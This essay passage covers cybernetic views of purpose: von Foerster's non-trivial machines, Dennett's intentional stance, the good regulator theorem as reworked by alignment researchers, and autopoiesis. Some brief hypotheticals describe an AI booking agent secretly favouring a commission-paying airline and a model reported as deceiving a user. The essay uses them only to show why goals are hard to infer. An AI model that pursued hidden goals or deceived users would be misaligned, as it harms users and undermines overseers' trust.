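Von Foerster liked to illustrate the problem with a small aluminium box that Ashby had built at Illinois. Umpleby recalls in *Anecdotes* (2013) that it had two switches and two lights, and that pressing one of the switches changed its internal configuration. Ashby spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work out how it operated. Von Foerster remembered Ashby giving the box to graduate students as an overnight exercise. At six in the morning they were still filling in tables, "pale and green", and Ashby told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. The real number was probably much smaller. The two switches have four combined positions, the two lights also have four,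 and von Foerster gave the box four internal states. Counting as before, that makes 4¹⁶ × 4¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. Checking one every microsecond would still take about 580,000 years.

Even so, a machine can be identified from among a huge number of candidates. The students did not have to check them one by one, because a single well-chosen press could rule out about three-quarters of those remaining. The mathematician Edward Moore proved in "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) that a finite series of tests can identify a machine's behaviour if the experimenter knows how many states it has and no press makes any state permanently unreachable. *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas* shows that von Foerster's non-trivial machine has the same form as the Enigma, the German cipher machine. Alan Turing and his colleagues broke the Enigma,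 helped by knowing how it was built and often being able to guess part of a message.

Von Foerster's argument still applies when nobody knows how many states the machine has. A machine could behave like a trivial one for a thousand presses and then change. Moore also proved that for any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results.

Whether a machine counts as trivial can depend on what the observer treats as its input. A language model with fixed weights and no random choice gives the same output whenever it receives the same complete text, so it is trivial by von Foerster's definition. A customer who treats only the latest message as the input will see a non-trivial machine, because typing "yes" may book a flight or cancel one, depending on the earlier messages. According to Fischer and Cretu (2023), in *Frictions*, Ashby similarly compared black boxes in general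 to conjuring tricks, which look miraculous only to people who can't see everything that is going on.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inferring a goal is harder than the exercise Ashby set. The students only had to find rules that reproduced the box's responses, but different goals can fit the same rules. Von Foerster made a related point with arithmetic. If someone starts with a positive number and keeps taking the square root, the result approaches 1, as it does with fourth roots or hundredth roots. Someone who sees only that the numbers have settled at 1 can predict that they will stay there, but can't tell which operation brought them there. Similarly, a room that stays at 20 °C may have a thermostat, or it may have thick walls and a steady source of heat.

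Suppose the booking agent rejects a fare of 650 euros and books one for 590. It may be keeping to the user's budget, but it would have done the same if it favoured an airline that pays commission. Armstrong and Mindermann generalised this problem in "Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (2018), proving that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. In one of these, the agent has the opposite goal and gets every choice wrong. Preferring the simplest combination does not reliably pick out the right one.

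Engineers can still narrow the possibilities. They could offer the agent a 590-euro fare without commission and a 610-euro fare with it, and see which it books. They can also look inside the agent. Whoever builds a non-trivial machine knows its rules, and only outsiders have to guess. The developers of a neural network are somewhere between the builder and the outsider. They can read every weight, but they did not choose the weights individually, and they cannot tell what the network is trying to achieve just by reading billions of numbers.

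### Beer's maxim and a broken thermostat

The British management cybernetician Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer worked mainly with companies and governments, and the maxim was a warning against taking their stated intentions at face value. If an office that exists to help claimants rejects most of them year after year, an investigator should start from the rejections rather than the mission statement.

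Taken literally, the maxim fails for any machine that malfunctions. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C has a stuck contact and heats the room to 30 °C. If its purpose is what it does, its purpose is to overheat the room, and it is working perfectly. To call it broken, the owner needs a standard other than its behaviour, such as the dial setting, the manufacturer's design or the reason for buying it.

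A defender of Beer could reply that the system includes the people who look after it. If the owner repairs the thermostat the next day, the larger system of owner and thermostat does keep the room at 20 °C. If a landlord leaves it broken for ten years, it becomes reasonable to ask whom the heat benefits. This makes the maxim a good rule for deciding where to look first, but it still needs an observer. A thermostat also clicks, uses electricity and slowly wears out, and somebody has to decide which of the things it does to call its purpose.

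### Dennett and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also made goals depend on an interpreter, and so does a 2025 theorem in which an observer attributes beliefs to a regulator. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett described predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and working out what it would be rational for it to do. A person playing against a chess program can predict its reply by asking which move would be best for it, without knowing its code. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and well.

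The interpreter does not decide whether the strategy works. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing every item. For example, one sentence can describe a row of a thousand squares that alternate between black and white with two exceptions, and that sentence is shorter than the full list whether or not anybody has noticed the pattern. Similarly, "It keeps the room at 20 °C" summarizes a long record of temperatures and switchings, and lets people predict what will happen if somebody opens a window.

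This gives Dennett a reply to the marble in the bowl. An interpreter can predict what the marble will do just as easily from gravity and the shape of the bowl, so there is little reason to say that it wants to be at the bottom. Dennett can also deal with the broken thermostat, because once predictions based on its goal start to fail, the interpreter has to ask how it was supposed to work or what has physically happened to it.

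Von Foerster was closer to Dennett than his slogans suggest. He accepted that observers find stable behaviour and can predict from it even when they cannot discover what produces it. Unlike von Foerster, Dennett offered a test for comparing interpretations by how well they predict and how much effort they take. Dennett accepted that, even with this test, two people could find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, with no further fact to show which was right.

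### Responsibility for the attribution

Asking who assigned a goal reveals easily missed assumptions. If a tester reports that a model tried to deceive a user, the tester has already decided what the system includes, perhaps the model plus its instructions and tools, and what would have counted as success for it. A second tester might describe the same transcript as a clumsy attempt to follow conflicting instructions. Second-order cyberneticians have no procedure for choosing between the two reports.

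Von Foerster defended this in his 1991 lecture by distinguishing questions whose framework already fixes the answer, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2, from questions that are undecidable in principle. He said that people are free to decide only the undecidable questions, and that whoever decides one is responsible for the answer. In his example, nobody can know whether a murderer was insane, so an expert who declares the murderer insane is responsible for that judgement and should not use objectivity to avoid that responsibility. By the same reasoning, a company that says its pricing software "wanted" to raise rents has chosen a description that leaves out the company's own role.

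This is a good reply when the rival descriptions fit all the evidence, but von Foerster assumed too quickly that they do. He called the origin of the universe undecidable partly because nobody was there to watch it, yet physicists test theories of the early universe against the radiation it left behind. The two testers could also look for evidence, for example by removing the conflict between the instructions and rerunning the model.

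The other common complaint is that this ethics addresses the people who design and describe machines and barely covers what the machines will do. Koering (2023), in *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, argues that people are the right place to start. Ethical questions arise in developing, deploying and using AI and in judging its results, and Koering holds that only humans can currently reflect critically on their own conduct. Koering also fears that algorithms may turn people into trivial machines. Von Foerster had similarly accused schools of teaching children to answer "six" and never "green" when asked for two times three.

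Von Foerster's ethical rule was to act always so as to increase the number of choices. Koering reports an objection from Mick Ashby (not the earlier cybernetician W. Ross Ashby) that the rule doesn't specify when to stop adding choices. Pangaro, drawing on a conversation with von Foerster, answers that von Foerster meant a thoughtful set of workable alternatives, not a large number of arbitrary ones. But an alternative is workable only in relation to some goal, so a designer cannot use the rule to decide which goals to build in.

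Mick Ashby wanted to put ethical principles into the machine, in what he called an ethical regulator. Koering objects that societies disagree about values and that Ashby never made clear how values would get into an algorithm. Koering also discusses an "ethical black box", which would be useful only after an accident, when it would let investigators find out why a robot caused it and who should answer for it.

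## The good regulator theorem and its use in alignment theory

Deciding what a machine is for leaves open whether it needs a model of its surroundings to do that job well. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that it does. Roger Conant was an information engineer at the University of Illinois, where Ashby had also worked. Designers of complex regulators had treated making a model as optional, but Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved it necessary. They also argued that the brain must model its environment, because it regulates things for its owner's survival.

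The theorem interested alignment theorists because, if every capable AI system must contain a model of the world, people might be able to find that model and check it. But when these theorists read the proof, they found that it supports a much weaker claim than the one in the title, and some of them began reworking it.

### Regulation as low entropy

One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the hunter's posture vary from shot to shot. The regulator is the activity in the hunter's brain, and the rest of the system is the bird and the gun. In general, the system's state $S$ and the regulator's response $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$, which here is a hit or a miss.

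Conant and Ashby began by defining good regulation as keeping the outcome within a set of good ones, such as hits. For the proof they switched to a different measure, the entropy of the outcome, which says how unpredictable it is:

$$H(Z) = \sum_{z} p(z)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(z)}$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$, and entropy is measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and three equally likely outcomes have $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585 bits. The best regulator minimizes $H(Z)$. This measure ignores whether the outcome is good, so a hunter who always misses does as well as one who always hits.

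### A wheel with three colours

In a simple example, a wheel has three sectors, red, green and blue, and starts with red at the top. A machine turns it forward by 0, 1 or 2 places, each equally often. A regulator sees the turn and moves the wheel back by 0, 1 or 2 places. The outcome is the colour that ends up at the top.

| Machine turns the wheel forward by | Regulator turns it back 0 | Back 1 | Back 2 |
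|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | blue | green |
| 1 | green | red | blue |
| 2 | blue | green | red |

If the regulator picks its response at random, each colour comes up a third of the time and the entropy is 1.585 bits. If it always turns the wheel back exactly as far as the machine turned it forward, red comes up every time and the entropy is zero.

But another rule always produces green (answer 0 with 2, 1 with 0, and 2 with 1), and another always produces blue. Both also have an entropy of zero. Someone who wants red has to add that requirement, because nothing in the calculation favours it.

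### The proof

Conant and Ashby first proved that under an optimal regulator, the state determines the outcome. For example, a regulator could follow the rule that always produces red, except that when the machine has not moved the wheel, it tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the wheel back 0 or 2 places. Over all turns, red then comes up 5/6 of the time and green 1/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead chooses 0 three times out of four, red comes up 11/12 of the time and the entropy falls to 0.41 bits. If it always chooses 0, the entropy is zero.

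This works in general because moving probability from one outcome to another that is at least as likely always lowers the entropy. So if a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in ways that lead to different outcomes, it is not optimal.

An optimal regulator could still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Suppose the wheel sticks after a two-place turn, so that turning it back one place or two leaves red at the top either way. Tossing a coin between those responses would do no harm, but Conant and Ashby counted it as unnecessary complexity. If the regulator settles on one of them, it gives exactly one response to each state, so its response is a function of the state:

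$$R = h(S)$$

Conant and Ashby called the regulator in their theorem a model of the system because its responses are the system's states passed through the mapping $h$. They acknowledged that an optimal regulator with unnecessary randomness need not be a model, so the "every" in their title is too strong even on their own terms. They also saw that "model" can be defined in so many ways that almost any claim about models is true under some definition.

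### Wentworth's criticism

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that this "may be the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. He had two main complaints.

Under the theorem's definition, an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, would count as a model. The red rule on the wheel is such a function. It copies the number of places the machine turned, whether the machine contains a simple spring or elaborate clockwork. Few people would call that copy a model of the machine.

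His other complaint is that the regulator in the proof has full information. It responds directly to $S$, so it doesn't have to infer anything. People usually want a model because they cannot observe everything that matters and have to infer the rest from what they can observe.

Part of this is easy to fix. The proof still works if the regulator can't detect the wheel directly but can detect the sound of the gears, as long as the sound always reveals how far the wheel has turned. An optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves as if it first calculated the turn and then chose its response, but it could instead contain a list that pairs each sound with a response and leaves out the turn.

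If the sound leaves some doubt about the state, the regulator has to act on probabilities. Wentworth therefore replaced minimum entropy with maximum expected utility. The best response then depends on the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each possible state given the data. But a regulator could still get from the data to that response without calculating the posterior.

### A note for a colleague

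Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator must actually store a model, and found four:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
2. Its data arrive in stages, and it has to keep something from the earlier stage until it decides.
3. Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later data determine which problem it has to solve, and the problems are varied enough that any two different posteriors call for different decisions in at least one of them.

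Suppose a forecaster reads some instruments in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague. That evening, a customer offers the colleague a bet on whether it will rain the next day, at odds nobody knew in the morning, and the colleague has to decide using only the note.

The note has to state more than whether rain is more likely than not, because the bets are not all at even odds. Suppose the readings put the chance of rain at 60 per cent on one morning and 70 per cent on another. A bet worth taking only when the chance is above 65 per cent is bad in the first case and good in the second, so the notes must differ. The same is true of any two different probabilities, because some odds fall between them.

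Now suppose two mornings had quite different readings, but both put the chance of rain at 70 per cent. The colleague should make the same decision in both cases whatever the odds, so a note that recorded the difference would waste space. If $x$ and $x'$ are two sets of morning readings and $M(x)$ is the note the forecaster writes after $x$, then

$$M(x) = M(x') \quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

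The forecaster can write the probability in any code, but the note must contain the posterior and nothing else about the morning. It is far more reasonable to call this note a "model" than to call the copying rule on the wheel one. The argument depends mainly on the bets varying, because a regulator that faces the same problem every day needs much less information.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that the 1970 theorem is not immediately useful for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Wentworth's version removes some of those premises but still requires perfect decisions and minimal storage. Real systems do not make perfect decisions, and a large neural network may have room to store plenty that it never needs.

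### Does a thermostat need a model?

An ordinary thermostat looks like a counterexample to the paper's title. It measures the outcome, the room's temperature, but not disturbances such as the weather, an open window or the number of people in the room. It has no record of how well the walls keep in heat or how powerful the boiler is, and it would still work with a boiler twice as powerful. The regulator in the proof, by contrast, observes the state it must respond to but never the outcome.

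Conant and Ashby considered feedback of this kind primitive, because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. But if icy air blows past the cow, its skin detects the cold and the animal warms itself before its blood temperature drops. They added that their theorem covers feedback too. That may be so, but in the thermostat's case the theorem establishes only that the switch responds consistently to temperature.

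*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a thermostat does contain a model of room temperature in the relevant sense. The disagreement is largely about what "model" means. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms, so its shape indicates the present temperature, but nobody could use it to predict how warm the room will be if the heating stays on for another hour. The theorem is true but weak if indicating the temperature is enough to count as a model. If a model must allow predictions, the thermostat is a counterexample to the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper.

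Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that, under certain conditions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a steady draught, for example, it needs a component that adds up past errors and so can hold a steady output, and to cancel a hum it needs one that oscillates at the same pitch. The principle is most secure for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. A simple on-off thermostat is consistent with the principle because it doesn't cancel disturbances perfectly, and the room's temperature keeps swinging between the points at which the heating switches on and off.

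### How much a regulator has to know

Whether a regulator needs information about the system also depends on how much the regulator has to achieve. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) drew alignment researchers' attention to a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had published in the 2000s. The post compares earplugs, which reduce noise without any information about it, with noise-cancelling headphones. The headphones can do much better because they pick up the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave to cancel it.

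With the letters used for the wheel, the theorem is

$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(S;R)$$

$\Delta H$ is the amount by which entropy falls between the initial state and the outcome. $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest fall that any regulator could achieve without information about the state. $I(S;R)$ is the mutual information between state and response, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A blind regulator can't reduce the wheel's entropy at all. The red, green and blue rules each reduce it by 1.585 bits, so each rule's responses must carry at least 1.585 bits of information about the machine's turn.

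Information alone does not guarantee success. In a game from the post, a computer picks a random string of five binary digits and a player enters another. If the strings match, the computer outputs five zeros. Otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who sees none of the computer's digits can at best reduce the output's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. One who sees a single digit can reduce it to 4.85, and one who sees all five can reduce it to zero. But a player who sees all five and always enters the opposite of each digit leaves the entropy at 5 bits.

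*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) does a similar calculation for agents that collect rewards over many steps. Suppose an agent can be in $n$ situations and has $m$ possible actions in each. An observer who knows the agent's reward function and learns which fixed rule of action is best for it gains exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about how the environment responds to actions. With 10 situations and 4 actions, this comes to 20 bits. There are $m^n$ possible rules, and each is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which is best narrows the possible environments to one of those shares.

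This number is the same for every reward function that does not reward all situations equally. An agent rewarded for reaching a particular room and one rewarded for staying out of it need the same amount of information, though not the same information. The calculation assumes that the agent acts perfectly and always sees its exact situation, and that the observer considered all environments equally likely before learning the rule.

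Other results do not require a perfect regulator. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that copes well with a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post for alignment researchers, calls this the "Causal Good Regulator Theorem". Richens and other colleagues later showed how to reconstruct an approximate model of the environment from the choices of an agent that can pursue many different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended that result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

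*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that an agent perform well on average. Suppose an agent must bet yes or no on an event whose chance of happening is 80 per cent after one history and 20 per cent after another, but its memory is the same in both cases. Whether it bets yes, bets no or chooses at random, it wins 50 per cent of the time on average, while an agent that could tell the histories apart could win 80 per cent. So an agent that performs close to the best possible level must remember the two histories differently.

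Nayebi also proved that bets at even odds generally show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely, while bets at many different odds show roughly what probability it is acting on. But an agent doesn't have to remember differences that its tasks never test. If yes is almost always the right answer, an agent that always bets yes will do well without modelling anything. Nayebi identifies this as a pitfall of the original theorem, which counts a constant response as a function of the state.

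An agent with a fixed routine may also need to know much less than one that could do anything. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give the example of a hidden coin that an agent can either toss again or leave alone, getting an unreliable reading of it each time. An agent that might leave the coin alone for any number of readings must be able to track infinitely many different probabilities. An agent that always tosses it again after one or two readings encounters only a few. So even a proof that a competent agent has a model of its own interactions with the world would not show that it has a model of the world.

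### Beliefs that an observer can always find

Artificial life researchers have built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. To account for them, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model but changes what it means to have one.

The paper describes the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action changes the environment and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. Together, the machines form one system that runs by itself.

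An observer then chooses a "good set", the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. These might be all the combinations in which the room is between 18 and 22 °C, for a thermostat, or in which body temperature is normal, for an animal. A set of combinations is forward-closed if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a forward-closed set with at least one member.

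Suppose, for example, that a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 19 °C or below, turns it off at 21 °C or above, and changes nothing at 20 °C.

| Now | One step later |
|---|---|
| on, 19 °C | on, 20 °C |
| on, 20 °C | off, 21 °C |
| off, 21 °C | off, 20 °C |
| off, 20 °C | on, 19 °C |

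These four combinations lead only to one another, so they are forward-closed, and they all lie within the good set. The observer can derive a belief for each state of the thermostat from them. When the heating is on, the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when the heating is off, at 20 or 21 °C.

The beliefs also change as a reasonable person's would. If the room is at 19 or 20 °C and the heating is on, it must be at 20 or 21 °C one step later. If the thermostat then reads 21 °C, it switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", includes the actual temperature. The reading would justify a more precise belief, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information. They proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update consistently in this way and always imply that its goal is currently met.

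This answers the thermostat objection, but the same theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its single belief, that things are somewhere in the forward-closed set, never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme, but they do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must start by building a model.

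The observer also supplies the goal. The thermostat's four combinations lie within 18 to 22 °C, and therefore also within 10 to 30 °C, so the same device is a good regulator for either goal. Virgo and colleagues state that the good set is not a physical property of the system. It may come from a designer's specification or from a biologist's hypothesis about an animal's evolutionary history. Their approach draws on Dennett's intentional stance.

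### What this leaves open about goals

All these theorems, including Ruffini's, describe what a regulator needs once somebody has fixed a goal. Ruffini calls a regulator good if some record of the world, such as a series of temperatures, can be compressed into a shorter description with the regulator than without it. The more the description shrinks, the less likely it is that the regulator and the world share little information. Ruffini adds that the regulator behaves as if its objective were to make the description short, but that objective comes from the decision to judge regulators by compressibility. This criterion doesn't determine which temperature to maintain, because a room that stays at 35 °C produces as simple a record as one that stays at 20 °C.

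The theorems also don't show that a goal will last. A forward-closed set guarantees lasting success only while the agent and its environment keep following the same rules. If somebody moves the thermostat's switching points to 24 and 26 °C, the room will leave the old good set, and an observer who wants to call the device a good regulator will have to choose a new set. Conant and Ashby let the best mapping from states to responses change with the disturbances, but they themselves held the measure of success constant. If developers retrain a language-model agent, it may keep an accurate model of airports and fares but use it to pursue a different goal.

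*From Maps to Metabolism* accepts that regulation requires internal models but argues that the theorem does not address what makes something a genuine agent with norms of its own. Virgo and colleagues mention taking the choice of goal away from the observer by defining the good set as all the states in which the system still exists, an approach they associate with autopoietic theory and enactivism. This would give a bacterium a goal that no designer had chosen, but it would also give the doorstop one, unless a thing that keeps itself in existence differs in some relevant way from a thing that merely lasts.

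## Autopoiesis and enactivism: does self-maintenance create purposes?

Unlike a doorstop, which lasts until something destroys it, a bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or it falls apart. Maturana and Varela based their theory of life on this kind of self-production, yet they concluded that bacteria have no purposes. Thirty years later, Varela concluded that they do. The later argument starts from much the same description of a cell, so the dispute is mainly about what follows from it.

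### The definition

Maturana and Varela defined an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components which, by interacting, continually regenerate the network. The components must also establish where the machine begins and ends, making it a distinct unit in space.

In a bacterium, DNA and the molecules that read it determine which proteins the cell makes. Some of these proteins are enzymes that build lipids, which assemble into a membrane. The membrane keeps the DNA, the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react. If it bursts, they drift apart, the reactions fail, and the cell can no longer make new membrane.

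Maturana and Varela sorted this activity into three kinds of relation. Relations of constitution determine which parts are next to each other, and therefore where the cell's edge is. Relations of specification determine which parts the cell makes, and depend mainly on nucleic acids and proteins. Relations of order determine when and how fast the processes run. For example, a build-up of a small molecule can slow the reaction that makes it.

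The definition concerns a system's organisation, not its structure. A thermostat with a bending metal strip and one with a microchip can have the same organisation, because temperature controls switching in the same way in both. A bacterium can change shape or switch to a different sugar and still be the same autopoietic system. Its structure determines what it can survive, so a cell with a weak wall may burst in fresh water that does no harm to its neighbour.

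Maturana and Varela claimed that autopoiesis is both necessary and sufficient for a physical system to be alive. They also held that autopoiesis doesn't come in degrees, so a system can't be half-autopoietic on the way to becoming a cell.

### Homeostasis, self-organisation and replication

Several familiar systems have some of the features of an autopoietic system without having all of them.

| System | Keeps something steady | Makes its own parts | Makes its own boundary |
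|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and room | Yes, the temperature | No | No |
| Whirlpool | Yes, its shape | No | No |
| Reaction in a flask that makes its own catalyst | Sometimes | Yes, the catalyst | No, a glassmaker made the flask |
| Virus | No | No, the infected cell makes them | No |
| Bacterium | Yes, its organisation | Yes | Yes |

Maturana and Varela called a machine homeostatic only if all its feedback happens inside it. A thermostat's feedback passes through the room, so by their definition the thermostat and the room together form the homeostatic machine. This combined machine is not autopoietic, because an autopoietic machine holds constant the network that makes its own parts, and neither the thermostat nor the room makes the other's parts.

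Self-organisation is a broader idea than autopoiesis. A whirlpool forms without anyone arranging the water and keeps its shape as the water flows through, but it doesn't make the water. A chemical reaction that produces its own catalyst comes closer to autopoiesis because it makes something it needs. Maturana and Varela still excluded it because a container, not the reaction, determines where it takes place.

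Maturana and Varela distinguished three processes that people often call reproduction. In replication, a system repeatedly makes things that are like one another but unlike itself, as a cell makes thousands of identical proteins. In copying, some procedure transfers a pattern to another object, as a photocopier does. In self-reproduction, a system produces another of its own kind through the same process by which it produces itself, as a dividing bacterium does. Only an autopoietic system can self-reproduce in this sense, but it doesn't have to, since a sterile mule is still alive. A computer virus doesn't self-reproduce in this sense even if it spreads to a million machines, because it makes none of the processors or memory it runs on.

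The definition is harder to apply outside biology. In a preface to Maturana and Varela's book, Stafford Beer argued that firms, universities and countries are autopoietic because they survive when their appearance and apparent purposes change completely. He accepted that this made them alive. But a firm does not produce its employees, who were raised by other people, and its legal boundary depends on courts. Beer's claim is plausible only if a firm's components are its roles and procedures rather than its employees, and then someone has to decide what counts as a component. Maturana and Varela did not settle whether societies are biological systems.

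### Why Maturana and Varela denied purpose

Biologists in the early 1970s often spoke of teleonomy, the appearance of purpose that an organism's inherited programme gives it. Maturana and Varela argued that no such concept is needed to explain how an organism works. An organism's organisation consists of relations between components and rules for how they interact. These relations and rules, together with the present state of a bacterium and its surroundings, are enough to determine the next state. Saying that the bacterium tumbles "in order to" reach sugar does not identify any further cause.

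They argued that talk of purpose is so useful because an observer can consider an earlier state and a later one together. A biologist who has watched many bacteria reach the sugar describes their swimming in terms of that arrival. Such a description saves a long explanation, as in von Foerster's example of the shoelaces. They treated biological functions in the same way. The heart's pumping has effects on the rest of the body, and an observer picks out one of those effects and calls it the heart's function.

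Maturana and Varela therefore called living systems "purposeless systems". They also claimed that an autopoietic machine subordinates all its changes to maintaining its organisation, but they meant only that a cell which undergoes any other kind of change disintegrates. The changes in living cells have so far been compatible with survival because the cells that changed in other ways are gone, so this pattern is not evidence of a purpose.

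### Jonas on machines that can rest

The philosopher Hans Jonas criticised cybernetics for ignoring need in an essay from the early 1950s, which reappeared as "Cybernetics and Purpose" in his book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Jonas imagined a torpedo steered by a human pilot whose purpose is to hit a ship. If engineers replaced the pilot with a device that converts signals into rudder movements, he saw no reason to think that the purpose would pass to the device, or to the torpedo as a whole, because neither needs anything. An animal chases its prey because it is hungry, and the feedback that may guide the chase doesn't produce that hunger.

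Jonas traced need to the way organisms exist. A machine such as a torpedo can sit in storage for ten years and still exist, but an organism has to keep acting in order to exist. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) quotes his description of organisms as things whose "existence is their own achievement". He called their condition needful freedom. A bacterium is free of any particular molecule because it constantly replaces old ones with new ones, but for the same reason it always needs a supply.

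The contrast is less sharp than Jonas made it. Microbiologists routinely keep *E. coli* at −80 °C for years, with almost all its chemistry stopped, and then revive it. Some other bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for decades without a freezer. So these cells can rest and still exist. Defenders of Jonas can reply that a warm, active cell that stops its metabolism soon decays, whereas a warm torpedo does not. That is true, but it shows only that organisms are usually precarious, not that all life is precarious at every moment.

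Jonas's second argument relied on phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience. He imagined a purely mathematical God who knows the position and motion of every particle. He thought this God would see matter passing through a region but would have no reason to regard it as a single individual struggling to continue. Jonas wrote that "life can only be known by life," meaning that people can recognise the struggle because they are alive themselves.

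My hunger may be good evidence that hunger exists, but it is weaker evidence about bacteria, because a bacterium has no nervous system and its resemblance to a hungry person is what is in dispute. The argument about existence by activity does not depend on such evidence, because anyone can check what happens to a cell when its metabolism stops.

### Varela's change of mind

In *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant argued that people can't make sense of organisms without thinking of them as purposive, but also can't establish that the purposes are really there. He doubted that another Newton would ever explain even a blade of grass without mentioning purpose. Maturana and Varela's position in 1972 resembles the sceptical half of this view. Varela and the biologist Andreas Weber came to believe that autopoiesis provided the scientific account of self-production that Jonas had lacked,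 and that it let them go further than Kant.

Weber and Varela attributed two connected purposes to every organism: to maintain its own identity and to make sense of its surroundings in light of that need. They distinguished an organism's environment, meaning the physical influences on it, from its world, meaning those influences as they matter to it. Sucrose molecules are part of a bacterium's environment, but sucrose as food is part of its world, because sucrose is food only in relation to an organism.

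Up to this point, the argument mostly redescribes facts that Maturana and Varela also accepted. Being food is a relation between a molecule and a metabolism, and a relation can be real without involving a purpose. Weber and Varela went further when they wrote that self-production is inevitably "a self-affirmation" and that even the simplest organism has a subjective perspective. People affirm something when they approve of it. A cell's chemistry continues itself, but showing that it approves of continuing requires a separate argument.

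Their account also fits single cells better than larger organisms. Weber and Varela said that a multicellular animal is not an autopoietic unit in the way a cell is, and that it inherits its autonomy through the organisation of its nervous system. An oak has no nervous system, so if the whole tree has purposes, they must come from somewhere else.

Barrett traces the concept of value in enactive theory and finds it "highly ambiguous" in Weber and Varela's paper. The original theory ruled out only behavior that would destroy the organism. It is unclear whether Weber and Varela meant to add positive values, which would give an organism reasons to seek some things.

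### Di Paolo: better and worse before death

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the enactivist cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a related gap. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, he argued, because a cell either maintains its organisation or has lost it. A slowly starving cell is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies. The concept therefore distinguishes living organisms from dead ones, but it doesn't explain what it means for a living one to be tired, ill, stressed or recovering.

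Di Paolo's solution was adaptivity. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, tell whether a change is moving it towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and act accordingly to stay within them.

Two imaginary bacteria each use one unit of stored energy a minute and die when they run out. Each has three units now. The first is in plain water and takes in nothing, so it has three minutes to live. The second has just swum into a patch of sugar and takes in three units a minute, so its store is growing by two units a minute. Both are fully autopoietic and have the same amount of energy now, but the first cell's store is shrinking while the second's is growing. The first cell is adaptive if it registers that its store is falling and starts to search more widely, but not if it carries on as before and drifts into the sugar by luck.

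Adaptivity resembles Ashby's ultrastability, but Ashby's homeostat changed its settings only after a magnet had passed a limit set by the designer. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires that an organism be able to respond as it approaches a limit, and the organism's self-production determines that limit.

Enactivists still call this work a development of autopoiesis, but it adds a good deal to the original framework. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive Approach*, describe the main theoretical advances as extensions of that framework, "perhaps even departures", and therefore consider the common label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading.

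### The argument in four steps

Put together, the enactivist argument for intrinsic norms runs as follows for a bacterium in a sugar gradient, a region where the concentration of sugar rises in one direction:

1. The bacterium is precarious. Its processes would stop if its own activity did not renew them. This separates it from a doorstop, which has no such activity to keep up.
2. Some events therefore help it to continue and others hinder it. Swimming towards the sugar helps. This step connects outside events to the bacterium's survival, and the connection doesn't depend on how anybody describes it. A biologist can't make sugar poisonous by choosing a different vocabulary.
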